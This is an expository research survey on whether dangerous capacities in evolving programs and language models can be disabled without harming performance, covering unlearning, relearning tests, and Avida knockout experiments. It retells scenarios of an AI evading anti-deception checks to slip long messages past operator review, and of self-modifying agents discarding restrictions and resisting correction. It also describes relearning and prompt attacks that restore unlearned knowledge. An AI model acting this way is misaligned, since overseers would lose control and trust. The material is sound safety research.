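# Claims that a dangerous capacity can be switched off in an adaptive system without losing performance

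## What it means to switch off a dangerous capacity

An adaptive system changes itself in response to feedback. Examples include a population of evolving programs, a trained neural network and a program that rewrites its own code. These systems sometimes acquire abilities that their developers regard as dangerous, and developers have often said that they disabled such an ability without making the system worse at its job. A small robotics experiment shows how this claim can be wrong. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a research team that disabled the gripper of a simulated robot arm, so that it could neither open nor close, and then ran an evolutionary search for ways to move a box around a table. The search found movements that pushed the gripper against the box and forced the fingers open, so the arm gripped the box anyway.

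The team had disabled the gripper's own motion, but the arm could still grip under conditions the team had not expected. A capacity is something a system can do under some conditions, whether or not it is doing it now, so the arm still had the capacity to grip.

### The four parts of the claim

A claim of this kind is complete only when it specifies the capacity, how the developers disabled it, how much performance on a stated task declined, and the pressure under which the capacity stays disabled. Pressure means anything that rewards or drives the capacity's return: selection in an evolving population, further training of a network, or a task that is hard to do without it. In the gripper experiment, the search favoured moving the box to as many places as possible, which a firm grip makes easier.

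A system can fail at something it is able to do. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, separate competence from performance and propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Rewording a question can sharply raise a model's score without changing anything inside the model, so a low score after disabling is weak evidence that the capacity is absent. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) draws a practical distinction between latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, and absent ones, which a model can acquire only through training. A disabled capacity may fall between the two if the model needs some training to show it again, but far less than a model that never had it.

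Switching off a dangerous capacity can have three outcomes. The capacity is gone if nothing specific to it remains in the system. It is suppressed if the mechanism behind it remains but no longer produces the behaviour in ordinary use. It is blocked if the mechanism works but something outside the mechanism stops it from having any effect.

The measured loss of performance depends on what the developers chose to test. Researchers usually test a forget domain, where performance should fall, and a retain domain, where it should stay the same. Retain performance tends to count as unchanged if any drop is within a set tolerance. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) allowed a loss of up to 5% of the original retain accuracy in their main comparison. Such a figure would not include losses on tasks outside the retain domain.

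### How evolving populations and language models adapt

Evolution needs replication, variation and selection, and a computer can supply all three. A program copies a data structure, alters some of its elements at random, and lets some variants leave more copies than others. Selection is often based on a fitness function, an automatic score such as the distance a simulated robot walks before it falls. Other systems have no score, and programs compete for the processor time or memory they need to copy themselves. In either case, a deleted function can return without anyone planning it. If a mutation restores the function and it leads to more copies, the variants that carry it spread.

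A language model is a neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. The model adapts through training, which adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the main stages of training. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, developers expose the model to an immense quantity of text, from which it learns to predict what comes next. In fine-tuning, they train that base model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the same weights as pre-training, so it can suppress a capacity or bring one back.

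A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so the pressure to restore a switched-off capacity comes from whoever trains it next. With an open-weight model, whose makers publish its weights, that can be anyone with enough computing power, and the makers cannot recall it after release.

### Four ways of disabling, and what each leaves behind

Removal means disabling a capacity after the system has acquired it, by editing or further training. An experimenter can delete instructions from an evolved program. In language models the usual name is machine unlearning, and one common method is gradient difference, which Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, write as the minimisation of

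L = −L_forget + L_retain

where each term on the right is the model's prediction error on that material. Training pushes the error up on the forget domain and holds it down on the retain domain. The formula concerns only outputs, however. A network can satisfy it by losing what it had stored, or through a shallow change that keeps the stored material from reaching the output.

Deeb and Roger define complete removal as leaving no information about the removed answer in the model's weights. Formally, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where I is mutual information, θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning procedure and Y is the answer. Suppose the answer is one that general knowledge does not settle, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. After complete removal of the true date, 1948, the weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been if the answer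 were 1949. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may sometimes require less than this, if the information is hard enough to reach.

Prevention means training the system so that it never acquires the capacity. For a language model, this usually means filtering documents with dangerous knowledge out of the training data. If the filter works, there is nothing to suppress. The model can still learn from any documents the filter missed, and it keeps its general ability to learn, so someone can later train it on the removed material.

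Confinement leaves the capacity in place and cuts off what it could act on. A sandbox, for example, runs a program without access to the wider network or file system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a close parallel, a fragile glass in packing material. The glass survives a blow because the packing interrupts the process that would have broken it, and the usual view is that the glass is as fragile as ever. Some philosophers instead hold that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without the packing. This dispute matters little for a sandbox, provided that any claim that the capacity is switched off mentions the sandbox.

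Whether a filter switches off a chatbot's dangerous capacity also depends on whether the filter counts as part of the system. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function and treat content filters as background conditions. By that definition, a filter that stops every dangerous answer leaves the model's capabilities unchanged, though it may considerably change what a customer can do with the product.

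Write protection bars a self-modifying program from changing certain parts of itself, such as the code that records its actions or limits its spending. This directly disables only the capacity to alter those parts. The program can still edit the rest of its code, including the code that calls the protected parts. Protecting the logging code, for example, does not by itself guarantee that the rewritten program will keep sending entries to it.

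### When the task and the capacity share parts

Whether removing the dangerous capacity (D) damages the wanted task (T) depends on which parts they share. P(T) and P(D) are the sets of parts that T and D need, respectively. We assume for now that each fails if it loses any part in its set. The letters in the table stand for parts of an imaginary system.

| Overlap | Parts of T | Parts of D | Effect of cutting |
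|---|---|---|---|
| None | a, b | c, d | Cutting c or d breaks D and spares T |
| Partial | a, b | b, c | Cutting c breaks D and spares T; cutting b breaks both |
| D lies inside T | a, b, c | a, b | Every cut that breaks D also harms T |
| T lies inside D | a, b | a, b, c | Cutting c breaks D and spares T |

Functional entanglement means that the capacity and the task depend on the same parts, so disabling one damages the other. Its direction matters as much as its size. In the last two rows, T and D share the same parts, a and b, but a clean removal is impossible in one case and easy in the other. Evidence that a dangerous capacity "overlaps heavily" with a useful one is not enough to show whether developers can separate them, because they also need to know whether D uses anything that T does not.

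In real systems, D may have several routes, each a set of parts sufficient to produce it. To break D, developers must then remove at least one part from every route. They can do this without disrupting T only if no route for D lies wholly inside P(T). In the gripper example, the ordinary arm movements that the robot needed to push the box gave it a second route to gripping. The sets can also change, so a network after fine-tuning, or a population after a thousand generations, may perform D with parts that played no role in it before.

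Researchers look for the set of parts each function depends on by using knockouts, in which they disable one component and see which functions fail. A diagram is a poor substitute because it can miss some of those parts, as a case in Lehman and colleagues' collection shows. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. When he disabled the elements that were not connected to the main powered circuit, assuming they did nothing, performance fell. The circuit had come to depend on some subtle electromagnetic coupling with them. In a trained network, the boundaries between sets are probably even less sharp, since a weight can matter a great deal to one function and slightly to another.

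### The recovery fraction

A capacity that returns only partly calls for a measure. The recovery fraction is the share of the lost performance that comes back under a given pressure:

recovery fraction = (after pressure − after disabling) / (original − after disabling)

In an invented example, a model answers 70% of a set of dangerous questions correctly. Its developers apply an unlearning method, and accuracy falls to 28%. Someone then fine-tunes the model, and accuracy rises to 62%. The model has regained 34 of the 42 percentage points it lost, so the recovery fraction is 34/42, or 81%.

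Dividing 62 by 70 would give 89%, but this simpler ratio would be 40% (28/70) even if fine-tuning had restored nothing, partly because guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right. Deeb and Roger's "recovery rate" is a similar ratio. They divide the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Their figures of 88% and above are therefore not recovery fractions in the formula's sense.

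The recovery fraction can also mislead. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that the raw gap between accuracy after relearning and accuracy after unlearning is hard to interpret when methods start from different accuracies. Dividing that gap by the accuracy lost in unlearning helps, but not completely. If a weaker method lowers accuracy from 70% only to 50%, and fine-tuning brings it back to 62%, the recovery fraction is 60%. That looks better than the earlier 81%, but the two models end up equally good at answering dangerous questions. To address this, the paper compares methods at nearly identical accuracy after unlearning and also considers accuracy after relearning on its own. Any report of a recovery test should include accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning.

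Whether a capacity appears to be switched off also depends on how hard evaluators try to restore it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning lowered the language model Yi-6B's score on the material it was meant to forget from 78.90 to 0.00. Further training raised the score to 78.21, a recovery fraction of 99%. The study also tested prompt attacks, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restraints), recovery from material in the prompt, and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely. None of these restored the material, so an evaluator who tried only these methods would have thought the capacity was gone.

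### Comparison with a system that never had the capacity

Even a recovery fraction of 99% does not prove that the disabled model still had the capacity, because further training can also teach it from scratch. A relearning test gives the model a limited amount of further training to see how easily the capacity returns. The test needs a comparison system that never had the capacity and gets the same training. In the invented example, suppose this system starts at 27%. If it also climbs to about 62% at the same pace, the capacity was gone and the fine-tuning taught it again. If it reaches only 33%, most of what the disabled model recovered must already have been there.

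Lee and colleagues made this comparison directly, using Korean as a stand-in for the dangerous capacity. They trained a small language model, the reference model, on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model, the "oracle", on only the English text. They then trained the reference model to reproduce the oracle's outputs on both languages until the measured difference between the two was close to zero, so that it behaved like a model that had never seen Korean. They also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the oracle in the same way.

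Next, the researchers trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The former reference model learned it much faster than the oracle did, while the fresh network learned at about the oracle's pace. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the unwanted capacity and addition and subtraction the wanted one. Something remained in the old weights even though the models' behaviour matched almost perfectly. No test of outputs on that material could have revealed it, which is the best reason for insisting on the comparison.

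The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes the Anamnesis Index, a measure of how well a model has unlearned material. The index is the training time the unlearned model needs to get back within a set margin of the original accuracy, divided by the time a model retrained without the material needs to reach the same level. A value near 1 indicates effective unlearning, and a value well below 1 suggests that some information remains.

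Deeb and Roger offer a partial workaround for when no comparison model is available. They retrain the unlearned model on some of the facts it was meant to forget, then test it on others that cannot be guessed from them, so any improvement must come from information still in the weights. They checked this reasoning with random birth years for invented people. A model that had never seen any of the birth years scored at most 31.2% after training on some of them, so little about the rest could be inferred from those. The method suits facts better than skills because, as they point out, it is hard to divide an ability such as writing code into parts so that learning one does not help with the others.

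Equal learning speed is also weaker evidence when a disabling method slows all further training, because slow relearning may then reflect that general slowdown. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, supports this concern. After a short relearning test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced fewer images of the forgotten class than a model retrained without it, which shows that an unlearned model can be harder to teach than one that never had the capacity. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, every unlearned model produced more, which points to leftover capacity. Each figure comes from a single run, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. The study has no such comparison for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, because training the necessary model from scratch would have cost too much.

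## Arguments for and against separating a capacity from the task

A relearning test shows what happened to one capacity in one system. Some researchers argue more generally that once a system becomes capable enough, disabling a dangerous capacity will fail or will reduce performance on the task. Others think many capacities can be separated from useful work, or that making a capacity harder to recover is worthwhile even if recovery remains possible. Most of these arguments rely on reasoning and invented examples, so their strength depends largely on whether their premises hold for real systems.

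### General reasoning as a second route to deception

Nate Soares, in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), considers developers who train an AI system not to deceive them. His argument has four premises:

1. In some situations, deceiving the operators would help the system reach its goals.
2. The system's task requires general methods for noticing useful facts and getting around obstacles.
3. Training against deception covers only the forms of deception that came up in training.
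4. Developers cannot train away the general methods without crippling the system.

He concludes that as the system gets better at combining its methods, it will tend to get the benefits of deception in a way that the training did not cover. In the terms used earlier for functional entanglement, one route to deception uses only parts that the task needs.

Soares illustrates this with a story about an AI that designs a bacterium-like organism with a diamond-like shell and sends instructions for experiments to a human-operated laboratory. Training has given it internal mechanisms that stop deceptive thoughts early.

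The AI prepares its longest set of instructions so far, then runs a routine that simplifies plans and looks for flaws in them. The routine finds that longer messages have led to disproportionately longer delays. These delays happen because operators stop to inspect long messages, which they often discard. The AI has no record of the discarded messages, because its developers kept interrupted cases out of its memory. It extrapolates from the delays it has on record and estimates a chance of more than 1% that the message will lock up the lab for 200 years.

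The AI then looks for the kinds of instruction that cause delays. Both length and novelty matter, and delays also correlate with the style of questions the operators ask that day. The AI would next think about operator review, but its internal mechanisms block this. A monitoring process registers the stalled work as a fault. When a simple restart fails, the process translates the problem into an abstract graph, a format the AI also uses for strategy games and network routing. Some points in the graph stand for operators, and numbers on the connections represent how carefully each operator checks the AI's output.

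A brute-force search of the graph finds a plan to send a dozen or so smaller requests first and then the long one on a particular weekday. Nothing stops the plan, because the blocking mechanisms have never operated on graphs. The monitoring process then translates the plan back into ordinary terms, finds that no knowledge was missing, and begins to investigate why the original line of thought kept failing.

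Every step in this story is also useful for honest work. Soares doubts that developers can simply extend the blocking mechanisms to graphs, because that might make the AI worse at strategy games and routing.

Soares calls the story fanciful, and it is evidence only that such a failure is possible. He writes that developers could avoid the failure by building a system whose goals deception would never serve, or by ensuring that the system never combines its methods deceptively. He thinks the second would take a much deeper understanding of the system than penalising deceptive outputs does.

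Soares's post reports several objections from Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center. Xu thought that people who want to train honest AI mostly plan to make it report its internal workings faithfully, so a scenario about penalties would not persuade them. He also asked why the nearest unblocked route would be a graph search and not something far more mundane. Soares replied that he had met researchers at major labs who thought penalising deception might simply work. He also thought training for faithful reports runs into the same problem, because a system can understand its own workings without caring to report them. He accepted that the question about the graph search was fair. That question also matters for testing, since a mundane workaround should appear earlier, in weaker systems.

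Other readers objected that the AI in the story applies its intelligence only to the experiments, while its avoidance of deception is a set of fixed reflexes. If avoiding deception were also one of its goals, the AI would check the graph solution for deception as carefully as it checks for delays. One agent can have two competing goals. If its utility is log A + log B, for instance, a small rise in A doesn't make up for B falling towards zero. Producing such a goal by training is hard, and nobody in the discussion had a reliable method.

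*Thoughts on solving deep deception*, a reply to the post, likewise proposes specifying the model's goals much more strongly instead of optimising against deceptive thoughts. A system with better goals would still be able to deceive, so these replies offer a way to make the system safe without removing the capacity.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related argument in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work. It does not depend on deception or on translating problems between formats. The premises are:

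1. A system searches for the option that scores best by some criterion.
2. Its developers dislike the winning option and add a penalty to exclude it.
3. The domain is so rich that other options score nearly as well for the same reason, and the developers cannot list them all.

When one option is forbidden, the system will tend to choose a very similar one. Suppose an AI scores actions by the happiness they produce, and gives heroin 95, cocaine 94 and jokes 40. A 100-point penalty lowers heroin's score to −5, so the AI switches to cocaine, which scores 1 point less than heroin did before the penalty.

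Yudkowsky's example follows such an AI through a series of patches. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. With more computing power, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty. It then plans to use cocaine, and after that to invent a drug the penalties don't cover. The programmers ban it from forcibly administering any psychoactive drug, so it plans to build a separate machine to administer the drugs, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary use. After one more penalty, its behaviour looks fine again. Later, when it has become too capable for the programmers to edit it against its will, it finds that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

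The argument that a system will replace a forbidden option with a near-equivalent fails where developers can check every alternative. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer who forbids the centre square can examine the other eight and confirm that none is a near-equivalent. Chess is too large for that, but its rules define exactly which final positions are wins, so nobody has to keep patching a chess program's definition of good play. Yudkowsky thinks most real domains have neither advantage. He gives the example of companies that respond to a new law by adopting a practice that barely complies.

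Paul Christiano, commenting on the Arbital entry, agreed that a system built to maximise something minus ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", but doubted that sensible developers would build one. Yudkowsky suggested that they really disagreed about whether advanced systems will search for the maximum of anything in a rich domain. He expected them to, including systems designed to choose whatever their overseers would approve of.

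The argument applies most strongly to bans on particular actions, and less strongly to the removal of an ability that all the close substitutes need. Penalising heroin leaves the AI able to obtain and administer drugs, so it can switch to cocaine. If developers removed that ability, both drugs would become unavailable, and the nearest remaining option might be much worse for the AI's purposes. Yudkowsky himself recommends letting an AI use only approved kinds of strategy. This avoids the endless list of bans, but the system then cannot use a good method that nobody thought to approve.

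### Supplying removed knowledge in the prompt

Even removing the knowledge may not be enough if a user can put it back. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue from in-context learning, the ability of a language model to carry out a new task from a description or examples in its prompt. Their argument can be put as follows:

1. A model with strong in-context learning can use knowledge that appears only in the prompt.
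2. Much harmful knowledge is a combination of harmless pieces.
3. Permitted tasks need those pieces, so unlearning has to leave them in the model.

A user who describes the missing combination can then make the model behave as if it had never unlearned anything. In symbols,

M(x) ≈ M′(prompt + x)

where M is the original model, M′ is the unlearned model and x is material from the removed area.

In the main example, a model defines a cat as having ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is also big and striped, and a zebra is something big and striped that gallops. If the developers remove the concept of a tiger, all five of its features remain, because cats and zebras need them. A user can then supply the definition in one sentence. Removing "striped" as well would make this harder, but it would also damage the model's reasoning about zebras.

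Shumailov and colleagues stress that this would be true even of exact unlearning, which gives the same result as retraining the model without the material, so their argument also applies to filtering training data. They conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs, but accept that these filters have limits too. Whether a question is harmful can depend on its context, and a malicious user can learn from a refusal which chemical recipes are worth having.

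The paper contains no experiments, and it concedes that models cannot perform every task perfectly from a description alone. A user can easily supply a definition, but not years of practical knowledge. The user must also have the missing knowledge or know where to find it, which is a real obstacle for anyone who lacks it. Someone who already has the knowledge may gain little from the model. In the Yi-6B experiment from *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, putting related material in the prompt did not restore what the model had lost, which is some evidence against easy recovery through prompting.

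### Rare facts, separate modules and the price of recovery

The animal example also suggests that removal should work when a capacity depends on knowledge that nothing else the model does requires. In the example, the concepts of cat and zebra together use every feature of a tiger. If recognising a tiger also required knowing about a particular chemical in its scent, and nothing else depended on that fact, deleting it would disable the tiger concept without affecting the other two.

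Some dangerous capacities may be separable from ordinary tasks because they depend on rare facts or specialised practice that ordinary work doesn't require. Removal then works only if the system cannot infer what was removed from what remains, as it cannot with Deeb and Roger's invented birth years. Real technical knowledge is usually less isolated. A good chemist can work out many things that no textbook states, and a model that keeps its general knowledge of chemistry might do the same.

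Specialised skills are harder to judge than facts because they draw on general abilities. Lee and colleagues' English-only model is mildly encouraging, since it knew English but no Korean and learned Korean comparatively slowly.

A second way to keep the capacity apart is to design the system in modules. If developers put the dangerous capacity in its own component and the task never uses it, they can detach that component without hurting performance. This removes the capacity at first, provided that the remaining modules cannot combine to do the same thing. The AI in Soares's story was deceptive even though none of its routines was deceptive alone. Modular design makes the capacity easier to detach, but developers still have to test what the rest of the system can do and what it can relearn.

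The third reply is that even if the capacity can be restored, doing so may cost too much to be worthwhile. Suppose someone will try to restore a dangerous capacity only if the expected benefit, which is the chance of success times what success is worth to them, exceeds the cost. If success is worth $50,000 to them and they have a one in two chance, they will pay up to $25,000. Raising the cost from $1,000 to $100,000 would stop this person, but not a government that has the same chance of success and values it at $10 million.

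The benefit of removing a capacity depends heavily on whether people can share a model that has had it restored. With an open-weight model, one person can pay $100,000 to restore the capacity and publish the result, and everyone else then gets it almost free. The protection therefore depends on what restoration costs the most determined person who is willing to share. If a company keeps its model on its own servers, outsiders can do only what the company allows, and a restored copy does not spread so easily.

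In an evolving population, the difficulty of recovering a lost function affects how long recovery takes, even though nobody decides whether to pursue it. Suppose recovery requires specific mutations that must all occur at once, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000 per offspring. If one mutation is enough, a population with a million offspring per generation would produce it about 1,000 times every generation. If three are needed, the chance falls to 1 in a billion, and the combination would appear about once in 1,000 generations. However, if each mutation is useful by itself, selection can accumulate them one at a time, and the delay may be far shorter. Developers who want to make recovery harder should therefore look for disabling changes that can't be undone through a series of individually rewarded steps.

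### When a rational agent would modify itself

In the cases so far, developers impose a restriction and the system works around it. A self-modifying agent might instead delete the restriction. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a perfectly rational agent would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its utility function (which scores what happens from 0 to 1).

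Each action in their model has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it also selects the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. It tries to maximise a discounted sum of future scores, in which a score k steps ahead counts for γᵏ, with γ between 0 and 1. The outcome depends on how the agent estimates that sum:

- A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. Its best choice is a function that always returns 1, which yields the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that total is 10.
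- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its actions. It is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident.
- A realistic agent uses its current utility function and recognises that its new policy will choose its later actions.

The realistic agent's value for an action can be written

Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γV(π′, h′)]

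where h is the history so far, a is an action that includes the choice of a new policy π′, and h′ is the history after the environment responds. E is the expected value, u is the agent's original utility function, and V(π′, h′) is the later utility it expects if π′ takes over, still scored by u.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent's first policy is optimal by this measure, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. An agent that has acted optimally so far might consider a successor policy that would act worse after some response from the environment. Because the agent gives every response a probability above zero, this possibility lowers the successor's expected value. Keeping the first policy would be strictly better, so an optimal agent will not choose the successor. The same reasoning applies at each later step.

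Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent makes the change, but the realistic agent does not, because its successor would have no reason to win at chess. Bill Hibbard reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but for an agent that modifies itself only when this brings a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop that requirement, so their result covers every optimal policy, regardless of how the agent breaks ties.

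The theorem makes demanding assumptions. The agent must start with an optimal policy and know how each action would modify it. Neither its utility function nor its beliefs about the environment can depend on the modifications. The theorem covers only situations the agent reaches, and it does not rule out tampering with the information the utility function receives, such as the chess program's report of who won.

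In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study agents that fall just short of perfect rationality because they sometimes choose a suboptimal action, have slightly wrong values, model the environment inaccurately or discount the future wrongly. They find that self-modification can make such an agent's performance deteriorate exponentially, and that an agent that began with the right values can gradually lose them.

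Under the theorem, a realistic agent has a reason to preserve its avoidance of a dangerous action in its successors if that avoidance is part of its utility function. It has a reason to drop a restriction, such as a disabled capacity, that is outside the utility function and lowers its expected score. Everitt and colleagues give the example of developers who make an agent explore in ways that reduce its expected utility. A realistic agent may then turn itself into one that does not explore. Soares likewise imagines an AI that writes another AI to do its work and does not copy over its own checks against deception. An agent that preserves its goals will also resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistaken utility function.

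### The utility–learning tension

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider a different danger, in which changes that improve an agent's immediate utility destroy its ability to learn reliably. They call this conflict the utility–learning tension. Their agent can change its learning rules, the family of prediction rules it can represent, its architecture, the computing system it runs on, and the procedure that approves changes. It makes a change only when it can prove that the change raises its immediate utility.

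The key quantity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a family of prediction rules is. It is the largest number of points to which the family can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no labels. Rules based on the sign of a polynomial of degree d have a VC dimension of d + 1, so an agent that keeps raising the degree keeps gaining flexibility. (Wang and colleagues call this "capacity", which has nothing to do with a dangerous capacity.)

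Wang and colleagues combine all the rules the agent could reach through its own changes into one family, G. They prove that distribution-free learning is possible if and only if the VC dimension of G is finite. Distribution-free means that some number of examples is enough to get close to the best rule in G with high probability, whatever the source of the data. If the VC dimension is at most K, the gap between error on m training examples and true error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most about

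√((K + log(1/δ)) / m)

for every rule in G at once. More examples shrink the gap, so the rule that does best in training will be close to the best overall. If the VC dimension is infinite, G can fit any labels on some sets of points of every size. For any fixed number of examples, some source of data will then defeat the learner.

Limiting each version of the agent separately does not limit the agent as a whole. A family that contains a single rule has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that can move between all such families can reach every possible rule. Wang and colleagues note the same problem in modular systems, where changes that are harmless separately can combine into a family with no limit.

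The proposed "Two-Gate" rule accepts a change to an agent only if it meets two conditions. The new version must belong to a family that the designers fixed in advance, with a capped VC dimension. Its error on separate validation data must also be at least 2ε + τ lower than the old version's, where ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error. The old version's measured error may be too high by ε and the new version's too low by ε, so a real improvement of at least τ remains. The required improvement also limits the number of changes. If true error starts at 30%, the best version in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, the agent can make at most ten changes.

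The guarantee holds only while the gate stays intact. An agent that can edit its approval procedure may be rewarded for weakening it, so the designers must make the gate unchangeable, enforce it from outside or require every change to it to pass a similar test. Wang and colleagues say they do not fully solve this regress. Their theorem also assumes independent examples from an unchanging source, which a system acting in the world rarely gets. Their proof that an agent will lose the ability to learn needs the stronger assumption that the agent's utility directly rewards flexibility.

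*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this work to safety training. Human feedback and similar corrections are also finite sets of examples, so an agent with unlimited flexibility might satisfy them without behaving well elsewhere. The paper further warns that an agent could make itself harder to correct later. The theorem does not establish this, because it shows only that a worst-case guarantee disappears. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that very flexible networks often learn well in practice without such a guarantee.

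### Evidence that would decide between the arguments

The informal arguments lead to different expectations about experiments.

| Argument | Expected observation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning provides another route to deception | More capable models deceive in ways that training did not cover, and blocking these ways harms the task | More capable models stay honest on unfamiliar tasks where deception would pay, with no loss on the task |
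| A search takes the nearest unblocked strategy | After a ban, the system finds a close substitute and loses little of its score | The system accepts a large loss although close substitutes are available |
| A prompt can restore removed knowledge | With the right prompt, the unlearned model performs about as well as the original | The unlearned model stays far behind with the same prompt |
| Rare facts and specialised skills are separable | Removal spares the task, and relearning is as slow as in a system that never had the capacity | The task suffers, or the system works out the missing material from what it kept |
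| Modules allow a clean cut | Detaching one module disables the capacity, and the rest is slow to rebuild it | The remaining modules already perform it or soon learn to |
| A higher recovery cost is worth having | Far fewer people or lineages recover the capacity | A cheap route remains, or one restored copy spreads to everyone |

Soares's argument is the hardest to test with a single system. He expects training against deception to look successful while systems are weak, so an honest weak model is little evidence against his argument. Testing a series of increasingly capable models trained the same way would be more informative.

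Experiments can show whether the two theorems apply, though they cannot refute them. If an agent predicts the effects of its own changes, judges them by its current goals and still adopts worse goals, it must violate some other assumption made by Everitt and colleagues, most likely perfect optimality. To see whether the theorem of Wang and colleagues applies, researchers could compare self-modifying agents with and without a cap on flexibility. If the uncapped agents improve on their validation data but do increasingly badly on new data, the tension matters in practice. If they do equally well on both over many rounds of modification, something other than the cap is protecting them.

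## Knockout and selection experiments in digital organisms and bacteria

Testing whether two entangled functions can be separated is easiest in a system small enough to take apart completely, and evolving computer programs come close to that. An experimenter can disable each instruction in turn, run the same evolutionary experiment a hundred times, and trace every change between the first program and the last. The capacities in these experiments are harmless: simple logic functions, the release of a molecule that helps neighbours, and a bacterium's ability to swim. They can stand in for a dangerous capacity because each experiment includes something that works against them, such as a penalty or a deletion.

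### How Avida works

Avida is a software platform in which small programs, called digital organisms, copy themselves, mutate and compete. Each organism is a list of instructions, drawn from a set of 26, that runs on its own simulated processor. Some of the instructions in the list copy it into a new area of memory, and random copying errors replace, add or drop an instruction. Each new organism overwrites a random existing one, so an organism that copies itself faster tends to leave more descendants.

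Programs can gain speed by computing logic functions on strings of ones and zeros that the environment supplies. Avida compares each output with the correct answers. A rewarded function brings the program extra processor time, and a punished function takes processor time away. Three functions matter here:

- AND gives a 1 where both inputs have a 1.
- OR gives a 1 where at least one input has a 1.
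- EQU gives a 1 where the two inputs match.

For the inputs 1100 and 1010, AND gives 1000, OR gives 1110 and EQU gives 1001. EQU has a 1 wherever AND has a 1 or OR has a 0, so

EQU = AND or (not OR)

A program that has already computed AND and OR is close to computing EQU. Programs often reuse such results because it saves instructions, so their functions become entangled without anyone designing it.

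To make a knockout map, researchers replace each instruction in turn with one that does nothing, and record which functions fail. If a program has two independent ways to compute a function, neither will show up as necessary, because researchers replace only one instruction at a time. The map also describes only one program. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2017) found in *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* that two programs of 100 instructions can compute the same functions but differ at every position. Knowing which instructions produce AND in one program may therefore not help to find them in another.

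### One function rewarded, another ignored or punished

*Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* (Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski, 2015) used Avida to test whether selection could separate functions that shared instructions. The experiments began with two programs, Ancestor1 and Ancestor2, that had evolved to compute several functions. Knockout maps showed that in both ancestors, the instructions needed for OR were only some of those needed for EQU. In Ancestor2, the same was true of the instructions needed for AND.

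This overlap is the hard kind if EQU is the wanted task and OR or AND is the unwanted capacity, and the easy kind if the roles are reversed.

For each pair of functions, the researchers set up four environments that each rewarded one function. Two of them ignored the other function, and two punished it. The researchers ran 100 populations of 3,600 programs in each environment, for 1,100 runs in all. The runs averaged 11,223 generations for Ancestor1 and 2,845 for Ancestor2, whose descendants took longer to reproduce.

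Each performance of EQU counted for 5 points, OR for 3 and AND for 2. A program that performed a rewarded EQU three times received 15 times as much processor time as an otherwise identical program that never performed EQU. If it also performed a punished AND three times, the multiplier fell to 9 (3 × 5 − 3 × 2). At the end of each run, the researchers tested the most common program in the population.

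| Ancestor | Rewarded function | Other function | Populations (of 100) that lost the other function when the environment ignored it | Populations (of 100) that lost it when the environment punished it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor1 | EQU | OR | 3 | 100 |
| Ancestor1 | OR | EQU | 100 | 100 |
| Ancestor2 | EQU | OR | 2 | 100 |
| Ancestor2 | OR | EQU | 100 | 100 |
| Ancestor2 | EQU | AND | 1 | 47 |
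| Ancestor2 | AND | EQU | 100 | 100 |

When EQU was the unwanted function, it disappeared from every population, even without a penalty. Mutations could break the instructions that only EQU used and leave the rewarded function intact, so selection did not preserve EQU.

OR and AND almost always survived when the environment rewarded only EQU. Ancestor1 performed OR once per lifetime, but after evolution for EQU alone, its descendants performed it an average of 21.1 times. An unrewarded capacity can therefore increase when selection favors a task that shares its parts.

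Punishing OR removed it from all 200 populations that had EQU as their task. According to the knockout maps, no single deletion could have done this without breaking EQU. But mutations can also replace and insert instructions, so the populations could evolve versions of EQU that did not output OR. They performed EQU about as often as populations in which OR went unpunished, and the difference was not statistically significant. Even the hard kind of overlap can therefore be temporary if the system has enough time and variation to reorganise.

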